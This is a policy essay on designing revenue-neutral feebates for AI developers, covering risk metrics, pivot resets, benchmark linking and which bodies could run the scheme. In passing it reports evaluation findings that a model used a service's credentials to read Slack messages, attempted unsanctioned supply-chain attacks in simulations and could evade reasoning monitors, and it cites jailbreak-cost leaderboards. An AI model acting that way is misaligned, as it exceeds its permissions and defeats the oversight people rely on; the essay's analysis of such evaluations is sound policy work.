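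Other proposals reward safety without charging for risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants a tax credit for AI security research, set at 25 per cent according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). Under ARI's *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025), a company would qualify only if it spent more than it had the year before. This benchmark moves, but it measures spending rather than safety. A company could also qualify every other year by cutting its research budget in the years between. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* proposes tax credits and incentives in government purchasing. Ball (2025) proposes protecting certified developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

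*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) suggests a deposit that developers get back with interest if their model causes no safety issues within a set period. The schedule has a single step, so a developer could lose as much over a minor problem as over a disaster. A reader commenting on *Data taxation*, an Effective Altruism Forum proposal for slowing AI progress, suggests a levy on models above a threshold that moves with the state of the art. The threshold would work like a moving pivot, but it would depend on a model's size, and nobody would receive a rebate.

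### What to measure

A feebate needs a number that rises with risk, as emissions do, and that an agency can average. The simplest candidate is the share of test prompts that produce a harmful response. AILuminate, a chatbot safety benchmark run by the nonprofit MLCommons, works this way. According to MLCommons' guide *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the official test has 12,000 hidden prompts per language, 1,000 for each of 12 hazards such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. Cutting the rate from 5 to 4 per cent removes as many harmful responses as cutting it from 2 to 1, whereas an extra mile per gallon saves less fuel in a car that is already efficient.

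A low rate is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. AILuminate uses single prompts rather than long conversations, and it doesn't measure usefulness, so a chatbot that refused every request would get the top grade. It also leaves out expert attackers. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a preliminary study in which the company PRISM Eval refined its prompts automatically and raised their effectiveness from 8 to 78 per cent in fewer than five steps. Scores for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, also depend on how much computing power the tester allows. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that raising this limit changed agents' measured abilities. An agency would have to hold the testers' effort constant, or scores would change even when the models hadn't.

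Another option is to measure how much it costs to break a model's safeguards. The research nonprofit FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks against each of four models to look for universal jailbreaks (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). These are attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biological weapons.

| Model | Cost of finding a universal jailbreak | Universal jailbreaks found |
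|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | about $58 | 448 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about $278 | 249 |
| Claude Fable 5 | more than $14,200 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | more than $14,200 | 0 |

These costs would make a poor pivot. Their equally weighted average is at least $7,184, but nobody knows the true figure because the search never succeeded on two of the models. If FAR.AI had spent twice as much on those two and still found nothing, the average would have risen to at least $14,284 without any change in the models. A feebate linear in dollars would also pay a developer almost nothing for raising the cost of an attack from $58 to $278, a nearly fivefold increase. The number of successful attacks is easier to average, but a developer whose model already has zero can't earn any more by strengthening it.

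Audits can cover things that prompts can't, such as how well a developer protects its models from theft. But an auditor's findings don't come as a number, so someone would have to decide how many points a missing procedure is worth. Passing an audit would work better as a condition for claiming a rebate.

The agency also has to decide which version of a model to test. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists Mistral's Ministral 8B twice, with and without a filter on its output. After several of its models reached the public internet during outside cyber tests, OpenAI pointed out that the testers had used reduced safeguards that "did not reflect ordinary deployment". A fee on what customers use should be based on tests of the ordinary version. Tests with the safeguards off are still useful because they show what could happen if someone defeats those safeguards.

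The most workable basis is probably how often the version on sale gives harmful responses when attackers put in a fixed amount of effort. This measure would not deal with catastrophes, which *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* also leaves out. A developer shouldn't be able to pay a fee and then sell a model that helps people make biological weapons, so a feebate would have to operate alongside a minimum standard.

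### What to charge, and by what weight

One AI model can serve millions of people, so the agency has to choose a weight to replace car sales:

payment = rate × weight × (risk score − pivot)

The neutral pivot is again the weighted average.

Suppose each model's fee or rebate is 0.1 per cent of its revenue for each point its score is above or below the pivot of 41.5. A developer earns $3 billion from a model that scores 20 and $1 billion from one that scores 60. If the agency assesses each model separately, the developer receives $64.5 million for the safer one and pays $18.5 million for the riskier one, a net rebate of $46 million. If the agency uses the developer's revenue-weighted average score of 30, the rebate is also $46 million. The two methods always agree when the fee or rebate changes linearly with the score and the average is weighted by revenue.

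Charging by model is still better. It shows the developer and its customers what each model costs, and it exposes any dispute over how to divide revenue between models, which an average would hide. But it would require many tests under MLCommons's rule, which treats any change to a system, even to its standing instructions, as creating a new system to test. An agency would need a less strict rule, such as retesting only after changes likely to affect the score.

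Companies that modify someone else's model complicate this further. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) warns that a threshold based on the cost of modifications would be easy to game, because a small amount of extra training can remove a model's safeguards. A feebate could charge whoever sells the modified version, based on that version's score.

The same paper describes a company's size, including its revenue, as relatively easy to measure but a poor proxy for risk. If the fee were based on revenue from a model, a developer that gave its model away would pay nothing, however badly the model scored. Use is a closer measure of exposure, but a developer can't count the use of a model that people run on their own computers. A count of uses would also treat one question to a chatbot the same as a day's work by an agent. Measuring the computing power used to run models would account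 for that difference, but it would make efficient models look safer than they are. Training compute is a worse measure, because training happens before anyone has used the model.

Revenue is the best starting point for models that companies sell, and estimated use is the best for models they give away. Using revenue also limits the reward for a chatbot that refuses everything, since few people would pay for one.

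The agency has to use the same weight for both the pivot and the payments. If the scores are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 80, their simple average is 52. If payments are weighted by revenue and the developers with low scores earn most of it, a pivot of 52 will put the fund in deficit.

### Five developers

Suppose the whole industry earns $10 billion a year, and five developers have 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of it. With those five scores, the neutral pivot is

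0.40 × 30 + 0.30 × 40 + 0.15 × 50 + 0.10 × 60 + 0.05 × 80 = 41.5

The largest developer, A, then replaces its model with a riskier one that scores 50. This raises the average by 0.40 × 20 = 8 points, to 49.5. The rate stays at 0.1 per cent of revenue per point.

| Developer | Revenue | Risk score | Before, pivot 41.5 | After, pivot 49.5 | After, pivot held at 41.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $4.0bn | 30, then 50 | rebate of $46.0m | fee of $2.0m | fee of $34.0m |
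| B | $3.0bn | 40 | rebate of $4.5m | rebate of $28.5m | rebate of $4.5m |
| C | $1.5bn | 50 | fee of $12.75m | fee of $0.75m | fee of $12.75m |
| D | $1.0bn | 60 | fee of $18.5m | fee of $10.5m | fee of $18.5m |
| E | $0.5bn | 80 | fee of $19.25m | fee of $15.25m | fee of $19.25m |
| Balance | | | $0 | $0 | +$80m |

If the pivot follows the average, B's rebate grows by $24 million and the fees on C, D and E fall by a combined $24 million, although none of the four has done anything. Developer A is $48 million worse off. If the pivot stayed at 41.5, A would be $80 million worse off.

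The debt repayment formula from the car schemes would make this worse. If the pivot is 41.5 in the year of the release, the fund collects the $80 million surplus. The formula then returns the surplus by setting the next pivot at 57.5, which is 8 points above the average. Developer A would receive $30 million for a model 20 points riskier than its old one.

A one-way rule prevents this by holding the pivot at 41.5. Loosening the pivot does more harm here than in a car scheme, because the most important decision may be whether to release a risky model at all. Compared with selling nothing, the release costs A $2 million in fees if the pivot is 49.5 and $34 million if it is 41.5.

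The one-way rule leaves the agency with $80 million a year. Returning it to the developers in proportion to their revenue would undo the rule, because that is the same as raising the pivot by 8 points. The agency could save the money for later rebates or spend it on testing and safety research. If scores never recovered, the scheme would in effect be a tax, and developers could fairly complain that the government had promised them a feebate.

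### AILuminate's moving reference

AILuminate already grades chatbots against a moving benchmark. It divides a system's rate of harmful responses by that of a reference system. The last column is for a hypothetical reference system that gives harmful responses 2 per cent of the time.

| Grade | Harmful responses | If the reference rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.1% or less of all responses | 0.1% or less |
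| Very Good | half the reference rate or less | up to 1% |
| Good | between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | at least 1.5 but less than 3 times | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | 3 times or more | 6% or more |

In a feebate, the reference rate would be the pivot, and a developer whose system was graded Good would pay no fee and receive no rebate. Only the top grade has a fixed threshold, which allows at most 12 harmful responses in 12,000. Ghosh and colleagues wrote that no system had come close to meeting it.

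The reference set contains the two best-scoring systems among those with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The reference rate is the worse of their two results. This guarantees that at least two models anyone can obtain earn a Good or better, which answers the complaint that nobody could meet the benchmark.

Setting the pivot this way would not balance fees and rebates, because the reference ignores how much people use each system. In the example, if the two best open models scored 35 and 45, the pivot would be 45 and the scheme would lose $35 million a year.

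The incentives are mixed too. A developer of large closed models can improve them without tightening its own benchmark, which largely removes the ratchet effect. But the second-best small open model is itself the benchmark, so its developer's ratio stays at exactly 1 however much the model improves, until it overtakes the best one.

Developers with both kinds of model could also manipulate the reference. Google's Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, was rated Very Good in the first published results. Only the best small open model can beat the reference, so the second-best must have produced at least twice as many harmful responses as Gemma. If Google had withdrawn Gemma, the third-best model would have become the reference, and Google's large Gemini model would have been compared with a less safe model. There is no sign that anyone did this, but a feebate would give companies a financial reason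 to do it.

Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference system to improve over time and raise the standard for everyone, but they set no date for choosing a new one and no limit on how far the standard can move. MLCommons ties every official score to a particular release of the benchmark, so the reference can stay fixed until the next release. In February 2025 MLCommons announced version 1.1, which added French. Its guide describes that version, but its product page still labels the benchmark v1.0. A separate test of resistance to jailbreaks is still a draft, version 0.5. A feebate would need a schedule for replacing the reference as well as a rule for choosing it.

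Tying payments to the grades would also make measurement errors expensive. Ghosh and colleagues say the software that judges responses is the largest source of error they have observed, and that the range of uncertainty for one system can span several grades. Much of the error cancels in the ratio, because the software judges the reference system too. But if each grade carried its own payment, a system near a threshold could still gain or lose a large sum by chance. A small error would change the payment only slightly if the payment varied linearly with the ratio.

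### Which way will the scores drift?

New cars nearly always get cleaner, so car schemes drift towards deficit. AI safety scores can move either way. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra replaced GPT-5.6 Sol as its most capable model in September 2026, evaluators compared the two and found that some scores had improved and others had worsened.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Effect on a fund with a fixed pivot |
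|---|---|---|---|
| Serious flags for misbehaviour in a simulation of ordinary tasks | 73 | 34 | deficit |
| Average success in long cyberattack scenarios | 27% | 59% | surplus |

The flags come from *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the software security company Socket. Astra performed 54,218 tasks in the simulation. In one flagged case, it used a service's login details to read Slack messages. It searched for login details more often than Sol did, but misbehaved less overall. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also concludes that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

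AISI reported on 28 September that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that its victims rely on. A feebate that counted such attacks would have moved towards a surplus. The success rates in cyberattack scenarios come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of what the model can do when asked to attack.

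These findings are compatible, because a model can behave better in ordinary work but misbehave more often under a particular temptation and be far more capable of doing damage. Safeguards can also differ in strength. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Astra resists jailbreaks much better than Sol. But OpenAI also found that Astra could evade the monitors that read its written reasoning when instructed to do so.

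The direction of the drift therefore depends on the measure used. Suppose developer A's score of 30 changes by the same percentage as one of these results, while the pivot stays at 41.5.

| If A's score follows | A's new score | New average | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious flags | 14.0 | 35.1 | −$64m |
| Success in cyberattack scenarios | 65.6 | 55.7 | +$142m |

An agency could combine the two measures into one score. If the flags counted for 69 per cent and the cyberattack scenarios for 31 per cent, A's score wouldn't change. With equal weights, it would rise to about 40. Developers and finance ministries would both have reasons to argue about the weights, probably more than about the pivot.

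Including capability in the score would also charge developers for building more useful models, even if the models never misbehaved. It makes more sense to let capability affect the rate charged per point. If a harmful response from a more capable model does more damage, each point should cost more, just as a higher carbon price would raise the charge per gram.

Scores on a fixed set of prompts like AILuminate's will probably improve, since developers can practise on similar prompts, and a fund that relied on those scores would drift towards deficit. Scores on tests that give agents new opportunities to misbehave could easily get worse, which would push the fund towards surplus.

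### Linking an old test to a new one

AI tests don't last long. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes a capability index with nine component tests and lists fourteen others as legacy. Safety tests also need replacing when their makers find faults in them. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that the makers of AILuminate's predecessor, version 0.5, found problems that could give people a false sense of safety. More than 100 researchers and engineers worked to fix these problems for version 1.0, and then found many more problems.

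Another reason to replace tests is that models learn them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* covers a 600-question chemistry test that Scale AI developed with a US government centre. Scale kept the questions from the models because, its head of policy said, models "overfit" to widely distributed tests.

A new test changes the scale, as the new emissions test did in France. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* therefore forbid comparisons between versions or languages. That is reasonable for advertising, but a rule that the pivot can move in only one direction requires converting last year's pivot to this year's scale.

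The agency can find it by scoring the same models on both tests. Suppose the five original models score 47, 56, 65, 74 and 92 on a harder test. The two sets of scores fit a straight line:

new score = 20 + 0.9 × old score

The old pivot of 41.5 becomes 20 + 0.9 × 41.5 = 57.35. The new scale also shrinks the gaps between models' scores by a tenth, so the agency has to divide the rate by 0.9, which raises it from 0.1 to about 0.111 per cent of revenue per point. Every developer then pays or receives the same amount as before. If the agency kept the old pivot and rate, it would collect $158.5 million a year more, even though the models had not changed.

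Real scores won't fit a line so neatly. Suppose B trained its model on prompts like those in the old test, and the model scores 65 on the new test instead of 56. The new scores then average 60.05. Using that average as the pivot would lower the other four developers' fees or raise their rebates because B gamed the old test. Leaving B's model out of the link keeps the pivot at 57.35 and charges B for the full difference.

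The best models for a link are ones that can't change between the two tests. An agency can keep a copy of an open-weight model and rerun it years later, while a company can update or withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers. In an early comparison of hardware benchmarks in MLPerf's *Press Releases*, results on the same systems improved substantially from one version to the next, even after allowing for changes in the rules. If systems can improve between tests, a simple comparison of old and new results mixes that improvement with the change of scale.

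The linking models also need to cover the full range of scores. Two models that score zero on the old test may score 5 and 25 on the new one, so the agency can't tell from the old results how to convert a zero. It should replace a test before the best models reach the bottom of the scale. Errors also build up over several replacements. If each link has a typical random error of 2 points, five links in a row have a typical error of about 4.5 points, which is worth $45 million a year in the example.

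### Resets when models last a few months

A yearly reset looks slow for an industry that releases models weeks apart. Epoch AI calculates that GPT-4 led its capability index, which combines many tests, for roughly a year from March 2023. The second-longest lead lasted little more than three months. Android Developers (2026) added GPT-5.3-Codex to a coding benchmark on 7 April and archived it on 9 June.

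The agency can keep one pivot for the whole year, even when developers release new models. It can score each model when it goes on sale and apply that score to the revenue that model earns. If developer A sells its old model for nine months and the riskier one for three, and its revenue is steady, its average score for the year is 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 50 = 35. The industry average is then 43.5 instead of 49.5. A developer gains nothing by timing a release around the reset date, because a riskier model costs it more from the day the model goes on sale.

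Keeping the fund balanced during the year is harder. A car market has hundreds of models, and its average usually moves by a few per cent a year. In the example, one release by A raises the average by 19 per cent. If A instead released a model scoring 14 at the start of the year, the fund would lose $64 million, more than all the fees collected in the balanced year. A reserve of 15 per cent of rebates, as in Hawaii's bill, would hold less than $8 million.

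With so few developers, the agency can avoid forecasting altogether. Car buyers need to know their fee or rebate when they buy, but five companies can settle their accounts after the year ends, when the agency knows everyone's scores and revenue. It can then set

pivot = this year's average or last year's pivot, whichever is lower

If the average falls, fees equal rebates. If the average rises, the pivot stays where it was and the fund has a surplus. The fund therefore never runs a deficit. Under this rule, a 20-point improvement is worth $48 million to A in the first year, because it also lowers the pivot, while a 20-point deterioration costs A the full $80 million. Developers wouldn't know their exact payments until the year ended, but they could estimate them from published scores, and the agency could collect provisional fees each quarter.

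Random error is a bigger problem, because under a one-way rule a measurement that is too low by chance lowers the pivot permanently. Suppose the industry's true average stays at 41.5 for five years, but each year's measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The lowest of the five measurements will typically be about 2.3 points too low, and by the fifth year that error will be costing developers about $23 million a year. Errors of this size are realistic. Epoch AI gives the OpenAI model o1 a 90 per cent range almost 3 points wide on its capability index, which is about a fifth of a year's progress at the frontier. The agency should therefore lower the pivot only when the measured average has fallen by more than the margin of error, and keep enough in reserve to cover the small deficits this allows.

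## Who should have the power to set and move the benchmark?

Running a feebate involves four powers: measuring performance, choosing the formula that turns the measurements into a pivot, changing the pivot at each reset, and collecting the fees that pay for the rebates. A single ministry could hold all four, but each can move a lot of money. In the earlier example, where five AI developers earn $10 billion a year, lowering the pivot by one point raises $10 million. Taking one point off developer A's risk score saves A $4 million if the pivot stays the same. A ministry that ran the tests, held the pivot still and kept any surplus could fill a budget gap by scoring everyone more harshly.

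### A fee by law and a rebate by decree

Car schemes relied on official emissions or fuel economy tests, which carmakers needed anyway, so there was little argument over measurement. Governments divided the other three powers in different ways.

In France, parliament created the fee through article 63 of an amending finance law of 25 December 2007, and the government created the rebate by decree the next day. The ecology ministry set out this legal basis in February 2009, in its answer to *Question écrite n° 27290* from the deputy Jean-Pierre Nicolas. The difference arises from article 34 of the French constitution, which reserves the base, rate and collection of taxes to parliament, while the government can usually set the terms of a subsidy itself.

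The government could therefore change the rebates within weeks, but it needed a finance law to change the fees. It raised the rebates in August 2012, but the fees didn't go up until January 2013. When it learned of the deficit in the summer of 2008, it could have cut the rebates by decree, but it chose not to.

Parliament's slowness doesn't explain the delay in correcting the fees either, because deputies changed the fee during the first year of deficit. Their only change, in the finance law for 2009, was to reduce it for families with three or more children who bought a car with more than five seats. The ministry told Nicolas that such families would otherwise usually have paid €750.

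### Legislatures, ministries and agencies

A legislature has the best claim to decide who pays a new charge, because voters can remove its members. But it is badly suited to correcting the pivot point every year, because each vote gives every affected group a chance to ask for an exemption. Large families in France had a better case for an exemption than most groups.

Ministries can move the benchmark faster. New Zealand's parliament let ministers set the fees by regulation, and they reset the scheme fifteen months after the fees began. But a minister responsible for a feebate usually has other priorities. The French government used rebates to support the car industry in 2012 and again in 2020, when it cared more about keeping factories open than about balancing the fund. A finance minister might have the opposite bias and keep the pivot too strict to preserve a surplus.

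An agency with a secure budget and a narrow legal duty can raise fees in an election year, but its bad decisions are also harder to reverse. Dividing the powers among several agencies has drawbacks too, as Canada found when one department paid the rebates and another was responsible for the levy. California's AB 493 would have divided them similarly.

An automatic formula leaves little to decide each year, because the legislature chooses the formula once and officials then enter the data. The closest legal precedent is an American charge on telephone companies.

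### A charge that resets every quarter

The Universal Service Fund subsidises phone and internet services for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Telecommunications companies pay for it with a percentage of their revenue from interstate and international calls, and most pass the cost on to customers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the industry, resets the percentage every three months so that the money coming in matches the money going out:

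charge = spending needed ÷ adjusted revenue

A private nonprofit, the Universal Service Administrative Company (USAC), does most of the calculating. It forecasts the spending, adds up the companies' forecasts of their own revenue and sends both figures to the FCC. The FCC reviews them, publishes a percentage and has 14 days to change it. If it doesn't, the percentage takes effect and USAC sends out the bills.

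The FCC's *Proposed Third Quarter 2026 Universal Service Contribution Factor* (2026) shows the calculation for one quarter. The fund needed $2,003 million, and the companies expected revenue of $7,222 million. The FCC subtracted the contributions themselves from the revenue, then took off 1 per cent for unpaid bills, which left $5,167 million. Dividing $2,003 million by $5,167 million gives a contribution factor of 38.8 per cent. The $2,003 million had already been reduced by $149 million to correct for earlier periods, which serves the same purpose as the debt term in a feebate's reset formula.

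Even here, officials have some discretion. FCC staff told USAC to put $125 million of unused money towards the schools and libraries programme that quarter. Without that money, the same calculation gives a charge of about 42 per cent. The reduced charge was still the highest in the fund's history, according to Broadband Breakfast's *USF Contribution Factor Hits Record 38.8% in Third Quarter* (2026). Neenan (2026) writes in *USF Contribution Factor to Hit Record 48.3% in First Quarter of 2027* that the FCC rarely intervenes after it has published a percentage. The agency has said it typically reviews USAC's calculations before publication.

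The formula has kept the fund paying for its programmes, as Congress wanted. But the charge rose from 25.2 per cent in early 2022 to 42 per cent in the last quarter of 2026, according to *USF Contribution Factor to Hit 42 Percent in Q4* (Neenan, 2026), and USAC has proposed about 48 per cent for the first quarter of 2027. Spending has been roughly flat, while the revenue that companies pay on has been shrinking. Lawmakers have spent years looking for another industry to charge, without agreeing on one. An automatic reset makes that delay easier, because Congress doesn't have to vote for each increase.

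A feebate would have the same problem if officials balanced it by raising fees on a shrinking number of dirty cars instead of moving the pivot.

### What the Supreme Court decided

The U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) to reject a conservative nonprofit's claims that Congress had given away its taxing power to the FCC and that the FCC had then passed it to a private company.

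The Court applied its usual test to the FCC's power, asking whether the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The challengers wanted a stricter test for taxes, which would require Congress to set a rate or a maximum amount. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that the Court had twice refused to create a special rule for taxes, and that a numerical limit can be very weak. A law that let the FCC collect up to $5 trillion would satisfy the challengers but barely constrain the agency.

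The actual statute contains no number. It requires contributions "sufficient" to support the programmes, and the majority read that word as setting both a minimum and a maximum. A friend asked to order sufficient food for five people has not followed the instructions if 500 pizzas arrive. The limit works only because Congress also restricted what the money is for. The subsidies go to listed groups, for services that are essential, affordable and already common among households. The FCC may update the list of services as technology changes, but it must apply the same criteria each time.

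The Court relied on two coal cases to assess the private company's role. In 1936 it had struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. In 1940 it upheld a law that let boards of coal companies propose prices to an agency, which could approve, reject or change them. USAC resembles those boards because its projections have no effect until the FCC accepts them. The majority did not think it mattered how often the FCC disagreed.

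Congress could probably write a feebate that passes this test. Revenue neutrality doesn't limit how large the fees are, although it resembles "sufficient" in requiring that they raise neither more nor less than the rebates need. In the balanced year of the AI example, a rate of 0.1 per cent of revenue per point moves $50.5 million from three developers to two others. A rate of 1 per cent per point moves $505 million, and the scheme still balances. A statute that required only balance would let the agency choose the size of the transfer, so Congress should also fix the rate, or at least a range for it, and define the harms the score must measure.

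The ruling offers less support for giving this power to an independent agency. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the majority but wrote separately that giving authority to independent agencies, rather than to the president or agencies the president controls, raises substantial constitutional questions.

### A second challenge to the same company

The universal service charge was soon in court again. National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Rules the FCC Lacked Authority to Create USAC* reports that on 15 October 2026 a federal appeals court cancelled the 38.1 per cent charge for the last quarter of 2025. This time the court relied on a statute rather than the constitution. Under the Government Corporation Control Act, an agency needs specific authorisation from Congress to set up a corporation to act for it, and the FCC had created USAC by itself in 1997. Congress later used USAC for two temporary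 pandemic programmes, but the court did not accept this as authorisation, according to Legal 500's *If At First You Don't Succeed* (2026).

The decision directly affects only one quarter's charge, but Consumers' Research has challenged every quarterly charge since the Supreme Court ruled, and the same reasoning would apply to all of them. On 30 November the FCC asked the full court of 17 judges to rehear the case (Neenan, 2026, *FCC, Others Appeal Fifth Circuit Ruling Against USF Administrator*).

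A legislature can avoid this mistake by specifying in the statute which body does the calculations. Each reset would still be a new decision that someone could challenge in court. If a court cancelled a year's fees after the government had paid the rebates, the treasury would have to cover the rebates itself or ask for them back. In the AI example, A and B would already have received $50.5 million in rebates, meant to be funded by fees that C, D and E no longer owed. The statute should therefore set a short deadline for challenges and require the government to withhold rebates until the deadline has passed.

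### The votes needed for a tax

The European Union can harmonise taxes only if national governments agree unanimously. Article 113 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires this for indirect taxes, and Article 192 requires it for environmental measures that are mainly fiscal. In 2005 the European Commission proposed that member states base their car taxes partly on CO2, but governments never agreed. Even an agreed tax is hard to update. The minimum fuel tax rates adopted in 2003 were still in force more than twenty years later. If governments ever did agree on an EU feebate, its law should contain a formula for the pivot, because a fixed number could stay in place for decades.

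Penalties are easier to pass. Carmakers whose new cars exceed the EU's CO2 targets pay €95 for every g/km of excess, multiplied by the number of cars they register. The European Parliament and a qualified majority of governments adopted this charge as part of an environmental regulation. It resembles the fee half of a feebate, but the money goes into the general EU budget rather than funding rebates.

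Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission also charges very large online platforms a yearly fee to cover the cost of supervising them. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions for Meta and TikTok, ruling that the Commission should have set out its method of calculation in a delegated act, which the European Parliament or the member states can block.

California requires a two-thirds vote in each house of its legislature for any change in state law that makes any taxpayer pay a higher tax. The "any taxpayer" wording, which voters added in 2010 through Proposition 26, is unusually bad for feebates. Before then, a simple majority could raise one tax and lower another by the same amount. Now revenue neutrality does not exempt a measure from the two-thirds requirement, because the buyer of a high-emission car still pays more. Proposition 26 exempts some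 charges, including those that cover the reasonable cost of inspections and audits, but a fee that pays for someone else's rebate would probably not qualify.

Two-thirds of the Assembly is 54 votes, and AB 493 got 35 in 2007. But the two-thirds rule applies to changes in statute. If legislators passed a feebate with its formula by two-thirds, an agency could probably move the pivot under that formula without going back to them.

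### What existing AI bodies can do

Several public and private bodies already test AI models or will soon oversee people who do. The table lists their powers as of December 2026.

| Body | Access to models | Power to measure | Power to charge | Independence | Speed of revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission's AI Office | Can demand it | Own evaluations or appointed experts | Commission can fine breaches | Part of the Commission | Several months for a delegated act |
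| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | By agreement | Own tests | None | Part of a ministry | Can change its tests at any time |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | By agreement | Own tests | None | Part of the Commerce Department | Can change its tests at any time |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Only if a developer hires an auditor | Private auditors, some with state approval | None | Pay can't depend on results | Criteria due by January 2028, then regular reviews |
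| Illinois, SB 315 | Compulsory audits from January 2028 | Private auditors | Penalties of up to $1m, then $3m | No financial interest on either side | Yearly audits; new law needed to change the duty |
| White House accord | By agreement | Outside auditor or evaluator | None | No government-appointed auditor | Whenever the companies agree |
| Industry-run body | Members grant it | Tests that members accept | Members' dues | Weak | Potentially fast |

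None of the public bodies can charge a developer for a score that is poor but lawful. The European Commission comes closest. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has allowed it to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and to evaluate the models through the AI Office, with access to source code if necessary. It can also fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can already move one benchmark, the 10^25 computing operations used in training above which the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. It changes this threshold by delegated act, and Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. The AI Office is a strong candidate for measuring scores, but the unanimity rule makes it a weak one for charging developers. It is also part of the Commission,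 which negotiates with governments keen to attract AI companies.

AISI and CAISI have the technical staff to run a benchmark, and AISI has already compared successive OpenAI models on the same tasks. But both depend on developers' cooperation. Developers currently risk fairly little by granting access, because a bad result brings some embarrassment and perhaps a delay. Under a feebate, they would also be charged for a bad result. In the five-developer example, E would owe $19.25 million and could avoid all of it by refusing the test. Voluntary access is therefore unlikely to continue once results determine a charge. A law could make testing compulsory or give any untested model the worst possible score, but either would make a research institute much more like a regulator.

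The American government has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a presidential order in June for voluntary government scrutiny of advanced models before release. On 4 October the president announced a new interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force. Its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due 120 days later, in early February 2027.

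### Approved auditors in California and Illinois

California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, gives the state a say in who audits AI systems. It requires the Government Operations Agency to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors whose expertise the state has recognised (full text in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency can suspend auditors for conflicts of interest or poor work. AB 1405, signed the same day, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

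SB 813 explicitly does not require developers to hire an auditor. It contains no levy, so it needed only a simple majority to pass. McNerney's office calls it the first framework of its kind in the country in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The law could supply a feebate with competent auditors, and competition among them might improve the tests. But a pivot needs every developer's score on the same scale, and the scores can't be averaged if auditors use different benchmarks.

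Illinois went further by requiring large developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year from 1 January 2028, under a law that only the state's attorney general can enforce (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*).

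These audits could be a condition for claiming a rebate, but they are less useful for scoring, partly because the law focuses on extreme harms such as help with weapons of mass destruction. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that when Illinois passed the law, people had only about a year and a half to build the necessary auditing expertise. The law's highest penalty, $3 million, is also less than a sixth of the fee E owes in the example.

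### The White House accord and an industry-run body

Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to develop standards themselves.

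Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors. The question is fair, but Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would gain if the government required accreditation.

Turning those meetings into a permanent body would have advantages. The companies know their models better than any ministry, can share details of attacks quickly, and could replace an outdated test in weeks. Their conflicting interests would also help. When the pivot follows the average, a higher score for A lowers the fees or raises the rebates of the other four, so they would watch A's results closely.

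All five companies share an interest in a pivot looser than the average, because they would pay less or receive more, and most would benefit from an easy test. They could also write tests that suit large companies but are expensive for a small newcomer to take. In the United States, the 1936 coal case would probably prevent a law from giving such a body the final word on what competitors pay. The body could propose a pivot to an agency, as the coal boards proposed prices, but an agency with little expertise would have trouble finding flaws in the proposal.

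### Capture by the companies that know most

Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, can happen without bribery. A testing body needs people who understand the most advanced models, and most such people work for a handful of developers or could earn far more by joining one. The body also needs the developers' help to interpret odd results. After a few years, its staff may share the developers' view of what counts as a reasonable test.

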